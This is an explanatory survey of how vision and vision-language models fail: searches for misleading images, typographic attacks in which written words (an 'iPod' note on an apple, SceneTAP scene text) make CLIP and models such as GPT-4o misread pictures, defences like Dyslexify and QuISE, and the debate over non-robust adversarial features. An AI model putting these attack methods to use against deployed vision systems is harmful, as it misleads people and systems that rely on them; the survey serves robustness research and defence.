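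The written descriptions mostly led to associations a person might guess, such as sheet music with a cello or a mountainside with a ptarmigan, a mountain bird. The optimised pictures led to stranger ones, including photographs of beads in which the model PaliGemma reported a leopard. Augustin and colleagues suggest the cause may be "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, though the beads in these photographs had none. The errors also carried over to seven other vision-language models.

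These photographs are unaltered, so they are not adversarial images in the strict sense, but they reveal the same kind of mistaken association. Their number also shows how much a search of a small collection can miss. The main weakness of DASH is that it depends on the detector, which may overlook an object that is present. The researchers use a very low detection threshold to reduce this risk, but this also discards some genuine errors.

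In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) edit photographs instead of retrieving them, which makes it easier to isolate a cause. They start with a rule the system should obey, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in the same lane. A diffusion model then changes one property that should not matter, such as the other vehicle's colour, and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. For each property, they make ten edits of each of 100 images that the system handles correctly, giving 1,000 tests.

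A vision-language model compares the original and edited versions of the images that caused errors, and lists the differences. In the driving example, it picked out blue, green and teal vehicles, although teal was not on the researchers' list of colours. Trucks were the most common type of vehicle among the failures. Adding a dust storm to pictures from Mars rovers caused errors in a model that detects large rocks.

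A property common among the failures is not necessarily their cause. Blue appeared in 69% of one set of image pairs, but if the diffusion model often chose blue, most of the successful edits could be blue too. SeFaR partly addresses this by making a new set of edits that change only the suspected property. Comparing the failure rates for blue and other colours would then show whether blue matters.

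Language models can also take over forming and testing hypotheses. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes a property that a vision model might rely on, then generates or edits images to test the idea. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of new images that should get high or low scores if the conclusion is right. If the vision model's scores don't match, the system starts another round of experiments. It usually stops after two to four rounds, with a limit of ten.

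The researchers tested the system on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that works best when the bird is on a beach. In a further test, each model had two dependencies. When the model needed both properties together, for example a wooden bench on a beach, the system found both in 80% of cases, while an earlier system without the checking stage never did. When either property was enough, the new system found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding one. These percentages come from just five models of each type.

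In existing models, the system found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crossings to detect pedestrians. The second dependency could matter for safety, since people also cross roads elsewhere. The system was worse at finding planted dependencies that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector's preference for aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's biases limit the hypotheses it tests.

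Other programs search for difficult questions instead of difficult images. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model, through trial and error, to take a picture and generate questions about it that another model answers wrongly. This method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and they covered 11 skills that none of the other methods had tested.

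### Looking for causes with sparse autoencoders

All these searches treat the model mostly as something to test from outside. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for the features behind an error. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations z as a combination of a few features from a large set, then tries to reconstruct z from them. Its training minimises

‖reconstruction − z‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

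The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at or near zero. Ideally, each feature represents one thing, even when a single unit responds to several. *FailSAE* (2026) proposes training such features to predict whether a vision-language model will answer correctly, and whether an error comes from an ordinary, unfamiliar or adversarial image.

A feature that predicts an error may not cause it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a network that identifies types of aircraft. Blurring the parts of a picture where a feature was active reduced the evidence for the network's answer more than blurring random parts did, so the features did mark relevant regions. Suppressing the features had a much smaller effect and never changed the answer. The network probably spreads its evidence over many features and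 positions, and blurring a region weakens all the evidence there at once. This would also complicate the direct test of the baseball explanation, which is to hold the stitching detector at zero. If other features carry the same evidence, the network could still answer "great white shark" even though the stitching caused the error.

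## Written words that change what a model sees

Some models misclassify an object if someone writes the wrong word on it. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note reading "iPod" (The Decoder, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*). The researchers call this a typographic attack. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, and OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, points out that pen and paper are enough.

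### Units that respond to a thing and its name

The attack exploits multimodal neurons, units that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One CLIP unit responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to the word "spider". By contrast, a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers reported in 2005 that a human brain cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name.

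Multimodal neurons also differ from the multi-use feature that probably caused the baseball error. Baseball stitching looks like a shark's teeth, whereas the word "spider" is connected to the animal only by its meaning, which CLIP learns from captions.

CLIP's image encoder has to do more than recognize objects to match pictures with their captions, because captions often mention a politician's name, a holiday or a brand. Text encoders tend to learn features for such topics. Goh and colleagues argue that either the text encoder has to give up these features or the image encoder has to learn visual counterparts. Writing in a picture is also a good clue to its caption. A photograph of a restaurant with "pizza" over the door probably has a caption that mentions pizza, even if no pizza is visible.

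### Success rates on ImageNet photographs

To measure how often the attack works, Goh and colleagues printed a word or symbol at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They then labelled the altered photographs using a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. This classifier labelled 74.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

| Added text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
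|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Their best attacks succeeded 97% of the time. These rates describe hand-picked words, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

The researchers found "shark" by trying short class names. They found the other three in the table by looking for units that respond to particular text. For example, the unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. As with the baseball, they predicted the error from what a unit responds to.

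Users soon found that better-worded captions prevent many of these errors when CLIP itself does the classifying. This suggests that the image's representation still contains information about the apple, even when the word "iPod" determines the answer.

### Tracing the word through the layers

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about written words. They studied versions built on vision transformers, which represent each tile of the picture as a list of activations called a token. An extra summary token collects information about the whole picture, and CLIP compares this token's final value with the captions.

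Tokens exchange information only through attention heads, and each layer has several working in parallel. In each head, the summary token receives information from every token, including itself, in proportion to weights that add up to 1. A written word can therefore affect CLIP's answer only if some head passes information about it from the tiles to the summary token.

To see where this happens, Hufe and colleagues added the name of a wrong class to pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At each layer, they trained two linear probes (simple classifiers) using only the summary token's activations, one to identify the object and the other to identify the added word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word stayed low at first, then rose abruptly in the second half of the network and passed 99% by the last layer in every model.

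They then looked for heads that attend to text. They added words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little text, and calculated a typographic attention score for each head:

T = Σₓ (attention to tiles with text ÷ attention to all tiles)

The sum runs over the photographs x and leaves out the summary token's attention to itself. Suppose a head gives the four tiles of one photograph weights of 0.10, 0, 0.30 and 0, and the third tile contains the text. That photograph adds 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 to the head's score. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All were in the second half of the layers, and the word probe's accuracy started to climb rapidly only after these heads.

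A program used the scores to choose which heads to switch off:

1. It ranks all the heads by score and starts with the highest.
2. It switches off the next head, along with those already chosen, by setting what the head adds to the summary token to zero. The head still passes information between tiles.
3. If accuracy on pictures with added text does not improve, it skips that head. After ten skips in a row, it stops.
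4. If accuracy does improve, it adds the head to the chosen set, unless accuracy on ordinary pictures is now at least 1 percentage point below the original model's. In that case it stops without adding the head.

The program chose between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model. In the smallest one, it chose 8 of 144.

A head might attend to text without causing any errors, so Hufe and colleagues also varied the chosen heads' attention directly. If A is the list of weights on the tiles, the new weights are

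[α, (1 − α) × A ÷ sum of A]

where α is the summary token's weight on itself. In the example above, the tiles have a total weight of 0.40, so α is 0.60. Raising α to 0.8 halves the tile weights to 0.05, 0, 0.15 and 0, and lowering it to 0.4 raises them to 0.15, 0, 0.45 and 0. The attacks became less effective as α increased and more effective as it decreased. (One figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the formula and the main text agree on this direction.) The chosen heads therefore help cause the errors.

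### What switching off the heads achieves

Across five sizes of CLIP model, switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with added text by 16.7 to 22.06 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the ordinary pictures by less than 1 point. In the model that gained most, accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 46.7% to 68.8%, compared with 83.2% on pictures without added text. The defence recovered about 60% of the accuracy this model had lost to the attack, and a little over 70% in the other four. It also worked on photographs of real handwritten notes, which the program had not used to choose the heads.

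Hufe and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, running a text detector on each picture and blurring whatever it found. On the same test, all five models were more accurate with blurring than with Dyslexify, by 1.7 to 10.8 points. Blurring requires extra computation for every picture, whereas switching off heads is a one-time change. Where the extra computation is acceptable, the main value of Dyslexify is its explanation of the error.

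The researchers did not test attacks designed to get around the defence. They argue that nobody can optimise a written word with gradients. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, as Square Attack does with pixels.

### Finding the heads without labelled pictures

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures to measure accuracy each time it tries a head. It also measures only where a head attends, which may differ from what the head passes on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They choose random directions in a head's output and calculate how much more attention to each tile would strengthen the output in that direction:

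attribution of tile j = Aⱼ × (Vⱼ − F)

Aⱼ is the attention to tile j, Vⱼ is how strongly the tile's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all tokens. The head's text score is the average positive attribution of tiles with text, divided by the sum of that average and the average for the other tiles. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The method usually selects heads that score at least one standard deviation above their layer's mean. It needs 1,280 unlabelled pictures with words added at known positions, and takes less than a minute.

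On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, the change raised the accuracy of five CLIP models by 12.4 to 22.8 points. The smallest model gained the least and the middle-sized one gained the most. The models chose the written word for 31% to 46% of the photographs before the change and for 13% to 23% afterwards.

The same team tried a second score in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to split each head's output into features. For each feature, they then measured how similar the pictures that activate it are to one another. Pictures that activate a "Siamese cat" feature look alike, but those that activate a word feature may share only the writing. The average similarity is called the clarity score, and a low score suggests that a head carries words.

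They also tried switching off a selected head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. Hufe and colleagues had already noticed that the highest-scoring head in their smallest model attends to the tiles more when a picture contains text, even if the text is only a watermark. The table gives average percentage accuracy across five CLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT contain photographs of handwritten notes.

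| Heads switched off | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| By text score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| By clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| By clarity score, only when active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The new methods' advantage is clearest on Disentangling, but that set has only 180 pictures. The Dyslexify paper, which used more data to choose the heads, reports higher averages of 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three sets, and the last is higher than both new scores. The largest model also lost 2.9 points on ordinary pictures, which the averages don't show. Switching heads off only when they were active cut this loss to 0.4 points. That version isn't entirely label-free, because the researchers used labelled pictures to decide what counts as active.

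### How often vision-language models choose the written word

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built SCAM, a set of 1,162 photographs that each show an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a second version of each picture, with the writing covered in the note's own colour. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so random guessing scores 50%. The writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points across 99 CLIP-type models. The table shows one of these, followed by seven vision-language models.

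| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the CLIP image encoder listed in the first row. On its own, that encoder chose the written word about two-thirds of the time, yet the larger LLaVA model was right on 85% of the pictures. The encoder's output must therefore contain plenty of information about the object, and a stronger language model seems better at using it. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference.

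A better encoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Westerhoff and colleagues built a LLaVA model on an encoder that lost only 25 points on SCAM when tested alone, instead of 65, but the new model did no better than the original. Switching off word-carrying heads also helps much less in vision-language models than in CLIP. When Liu and colleagues did this in seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 points. One likely reason is that these language models receive the tile tokens directly, so information about a word can reach them by many routes besides a summary token.

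The newest closed model in the SCAM test dates from May 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. SCAM is also a fairly easy test, since each note carries an unrelated word. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes a stronger attack called SceneTAP, in which a language model chooses text that suits the scene and decides where to put it. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested two open models on 600 pictures from SCAM, SceneTAP and a third set in which a model writes the misleading text. Misleading text lowered average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%.

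Lu and colleagues also found that blurring the added text, rotating it or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%. Faint perturbations, which can also fool these models ("Fooling models whose weights are hidden"), depend on exact pixel values rather than on meaning.

### Protecting models that need to read

Switching off the heads that carry words also makes CLIP worse at reading. In a test where CLIP had to pick the word shown in a picture from a list, Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend it only where misleading text is a greater danger than poorer reading. One such case is classifying skin lesions, where added text lowered a model's accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

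This loss is unacceptable in a car that must read road signs. Switching the heads off only when they are active wouldn't help, because a genuine sign activates them too. The model must use text for some questions and ignore it for others.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a picture and a written instruction, which can specify whether to represent the object or the text in the picture. When the researchers put a wrong class name in the middle of ImageNet pictures, an instruction to ignore text made the encoder more robust. The warning in the SCAM test may have failed because it reached only the language model, after the encoder had processed the picture.

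QuISE works with closed models because it changes only the picture. It finds text that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing the text in each with a different irrelevant word. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original picture. For a question such as "What is the speed limit?", the two copies should produce different answers or none, so QuISE keeps the model's original reading of the sign.

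In tests on four vision-language models, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by misleading text, and spoiled 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the text. Both figures come from pictures with misleading text, so they don't measure the effect on questions that require reading. QuISE can't help when a question requires reading text that is false. If someone puts up a forged speed-limit sign, the two copies will again disagree, and QuISE will keep the answer based on the forgery.

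## Whether small perturbations carry real information about the class

The word "iPod" misleads CLIP because writing in a picture is usually a good guide to its caption. A faint perturbation looks like noise, and early researchers mostly blamed its effect on flaws in the network, such as overfitting to the training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many perturbations exploit patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs. On this view, an attacker gets a network to classify a photograph of a dog as a cat by adding faint patterns that are more common in photographs of cats. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only to get labels right can learn to use them because they help predict the label.

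If perturbations exploit only flaws in a network, better training should remove those flaws without reducing accuracy. But if they exploit patterns that also help it classify ordinary photographs, the network may have to give up some accuracy to resist them.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. They consider two classes, with y = +1 for one and y = −1 for the other, and scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

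E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is also robust if, for some γ above zero,

E[ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

so it still points to the right class on average after the attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ at zero.

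A feature can predict the class very well and still be easy to reverse if it varies little within each class. Suppose a network can use two measurements to tell cats from dogs, and an attacker can move either one by 0.2. In the invented example below, each measurement follows a bell curve within each class.

| Measurement | Average for cats and dogs | Spread within a class | Usefulness, before → after attack | Accuracy, before → after attack |
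|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | +1 and −1 | 1 | 0.71 → 0.57 | 84% → 79% |
| Faint texture | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 → −0.89 | 98% → 2% |

The faint texture predicts the class of ordinary images better, so the classifier learns to rely on it. But a change of 0.2 is enough to give a typical cat the texture of a typical dog. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a similar mathematical model, in which a classifier is fragile because the differences between the classes are small when measured by the attacker's norm.

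### Training only on mislabelled images

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations alone could teach a network about the classes. They did this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and used 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to push the network towards that class.
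3. They gave each altered image the target class as its label. A dog perturbed towards "cat" still looked like a dog to people, but its label was now "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the original network, the new network should learn nothing about real cats from them. In one version, the researchers chose each target class at random. In the other, they changed every class to the next one in the list, so all cats became "deer" and all dogs became "frog". They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes.

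| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, systematically shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also beat that on a newer test set for the same ten classes, scoring 55% after random relabelling and 44% after systematic relabelling.

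Systematic relabelling gives lower accuracy than random relabelling but better evidence, because robust features can help the network when the labels are random. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the new label. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are half cats, at 1.1, and half dogs, at −0.9, so their average is 0.1, while the average for images labelled "dog" is −0.1. A network could learn from this small difference that a high value means "cat", which is true of ordinary photographs. With systematic labels, the cats are all labelled "dog" and have a value of 0.9, while the dogs are labelled "cat" and have a value of −0.9, so the network would learn from this feature that a high value means "dog", which is false of ordinary photographs.

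Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a simple classifier on only ten robust features. After training on the randomly labelled set, it scored 23.5% on ordinary test images, so robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3%. After training on the systematically labelled set, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in the systematic version.

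In that version, the new network could have fitted its training labels by recognising the visible animal and naming the next class in the list. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by shifting the labels of the test images in the same way. The network's predictions matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, compared with 43.7% for the true ones. When they repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on a network trained to resist attacks, the new network's predictions matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the true ones 5.8%. The original result therefore depends on perturbations from a network that uses fragile features.

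Another objection, from Eric Wallace, was that the new network might just be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying helps on new photographs only if what the network copies is useful there. For example, a mediocre model might label a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background. A second network trained on that label could learn to link green with frogs, which would help it recognize real frogs.

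Shared non-robust features would also explain why, in 2013, perturbations made for one network fooled others trained on different photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the systematically relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial images made for the original network.

### Filtering the training images

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from the training set. Nobody has a list of these features, so they used a network trained to resist attacks as a filter. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's last hidden layer as the training image did. They gave the result the training image's label. Features that the robust network ignored still came mostly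 from the random image, so they had little connection with the label.

They then trained a new network in the usual way, without showing it any attacks. As a control, they made another set using an ordinary network as the filter. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, with L2 budgets for the attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
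| Images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Images filtered through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary images, with training against attacks | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images made the network much more robust, so the data must be part of the cause of its vulnerability. But at the larger perturbation limit, the network trained on filtered images was less than a third as robust as one trained directly for robustness. Either the filter missed some fragile features, or fragile features are only part of the explanation.

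### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial images carry no such information. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class, which may add real signs of that class. For example, it may make a photograph of a dog slightly bluer to get the answer "plane", because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran tried to avoid this by training ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same task and minimising

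L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target class. The second keeps the other networks' predictions on the correct class y, so the perturbation has to affect f alone. The table compares this method with ordinary PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the resulting images with systematically shifted labels.

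| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the original network almost every time, but they rarely fooled a new one, and training on them taught it nothing useful about the true classes. The second term may do more than keep out signs of the target class, because it also rewards stronger signs of the original class, which would make the shifted labels easier for the new network to learn.

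The results for ordinary PGD are also weaker than in the original experiment, because here the new network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones. With L2 perturbations, they matched the true labels more often, at 33.2% against 27.3% for the shifted ones. Networks can therefore learn from non-robust features when visible features indicate a different class, but which kind they rely on more depends on the attack.

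Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is entirely black (−1) or white (+1), apart from random pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its output on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to learn a very irregular boundary between the classes. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorised those labels, it was robust.

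Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they never meant to claim that every adversarial image exploits useful features, only that many do, so fixing a network's flaws won't eliminate them all. They also think Nakkiran's images support their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

Their formal definition is harder to defend. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same values on all ordinary images. Goh made a similar point by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. The definition counts the combined feature as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but argue that such features could not explain the experiment. They say an attack would reverse only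 the useless part, so a network trained on the systematic labels would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images.

Nakkiran also pointed out that an attacker who could imperceptibly alter every training image could use the same method to corrupt a network while leaving all the labels correct. Because the experiment is symmetric, the 43.7% figure means that the trained network would give the attacker's shifted answer for about that share of ordinary photographs.

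### Other ways of training

All these experiments used supervised training, in which a network learns to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful more generally. They made filtered image sets in the same way as Ilyas and colleagues and used them for three kinds of training that need no labels:

- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture;
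- masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in missing parts of a picture;
- diffusion training, which teaches it to remove noise.

They then trained a simple classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary training images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all four kinds of training, including supervised, was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust images was 0.645 with supervised training and 0.141 with diffusion training.

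Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular kind of training. They also found that adversarial images transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways.

This narrows the original claim without refuting it. The claim by Ilyas and colleagues required the patterns to predict labels, and Li and colleagues again found that they do. But a pattern that predicts the label may be little help in reconstructing a missing part of a picture, because it is so faint that errors in it hardly affect the result. In contrastive learning, the random crops and colour changes may destroy some of the pattern. Part of the dispute is therefore whether a "real" feature must be useful for anything besides predicting labels.

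Li and colleagues also doubted that the filtered images produce robust networks. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of networks trained on these images with supervision to 12.37% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They concluded that robust features in the data are not enough and that training must also address weaknesses in the model.

### Repetitions and revisions in 2026

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with systematic ones. The main result held up, although accuracy with systematic labels was ten percentage points lower than in 2019.

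They then estimated how many adversarial images exploit features of the data and how many exploit flaws in one network. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities and calculated

score = distance between the probabilities for the original and adversarial images ÷ typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes

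A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the other networks' output about as much as replacing the picture with one from the target class. A score near 0 means their output hardly changes, so the perturbation probably exploits a flaw in the attacked network.

At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful adversarial images scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. An attack with a small budget can often exploit only flaws specific to one network, while an attack at 8/255 nearly always changes something that other networks also use. Nakkiran's images are therefore possible at 8/255, but an ordinary attack rarely produces them.

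The score counts any reaction that the networks share as a sign of a useful feature, but five networks with the same design and training data could also share a flaw. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for other differences between the two kinds of image. When they randomly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured ordinary adversarial images, 95.1% kept the target label. Of images made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the correct class.

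They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 3/255, it reduced the share of low-scoring adversarial images from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed the same, at an average L-infinity size of 0.013, compared with 0.051 for a network trained directly against attacks. As Engstrom and colleagues had predicted, a method can remove many of the flaws while leaving the non-robust features as fragile as before.

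Crawford and colleagues also used the score to examine the filtered images. A network trained on their version of these images classified 42.2% of test images correctly at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for direct training against attacks. The 8/255 test is harder than the one in 2019, because changing every value by 8/255 is over three times the original L2 budget. Only 9.6% of successful adversarial images at 8/255 scored below 0.1, so most of them exploited shared features. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images meant to exclude them. If so, Li and colleagues' weak results reflect the difficulty of filtering images and do not show that robust features would be insufficient.

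Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, extended the random version to five sets of medical images, including scans and tissue samples. Networks trained only on relabelled images did better than chance on all five. They scored 59.24% on one set of tissue images, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers did not test systematic relabelling, so robust features may have contributed to these figures.

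The researchers also measured what happens when a network relies less on non-robust features. Training against attacks lowered accuracy on the ordinary tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on copies altered by blur, noise, compression and similar changes. In this case, the non-robust features were useful only when new images closely resembled the training set. A hospital with a different scanner might therefore be better off with the network trained against attacks, though the researchers tested only artificial changes to small images.

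The relabelling results may also fit other explanations. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another inside the network (see "Geometric explanations of why small perturbations work").

### Whether people respond to the same patterns

If non-robust features are real patterns in photographs, human vision might also be slightly sensitive to them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations that transfer strongly between networks, and added a step that imitates early human vision. People saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, some pictures carried the same perturbation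 upside down, which adds as much noise but no longer lines up with the picture.

The perturbations pushed people's answers towards the class the attacker had chosen. But they were fairly strong, at up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, or four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A person with time to look could see that something had changed. The experiment shows that people and networks share some sensitivity to these perturbations, but not that people make the same errors under ordinary conditions.

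Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, some of only 2 brightness levels. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat, whether or not the photograph contained one. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

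This comparison can detect a preference much too slight to change how a person would label the image. In an example from Veerabadran and colleagues, a network confidently labels a perturbed image of an elephant "clock", while a person might dismiss the perturbation as a harmless imaging fault. The effect fits the idea that perturbations contain some real information about the target class, but people evidently give that information far less weight than networks do.

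*Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict a network's answer for many kinds of picture, including collages of features, patterns like television static, handwritten digits and 3D objects. Many of these are not faintly perturbed photographs, so the result provides little evidence about non-robust features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* also disputes the first paper's wider conclusion, reporting that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from picture to picture. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, since a colour in the picture might fit only one of the few answers available. Once the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

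Veerabadran and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making both pictures from the same photograph, so people can't choose between them based on anything the pictures share. But the perturbation might add a little colour or texture associated with the target class, and people may respond to that without seeing the object's shape.

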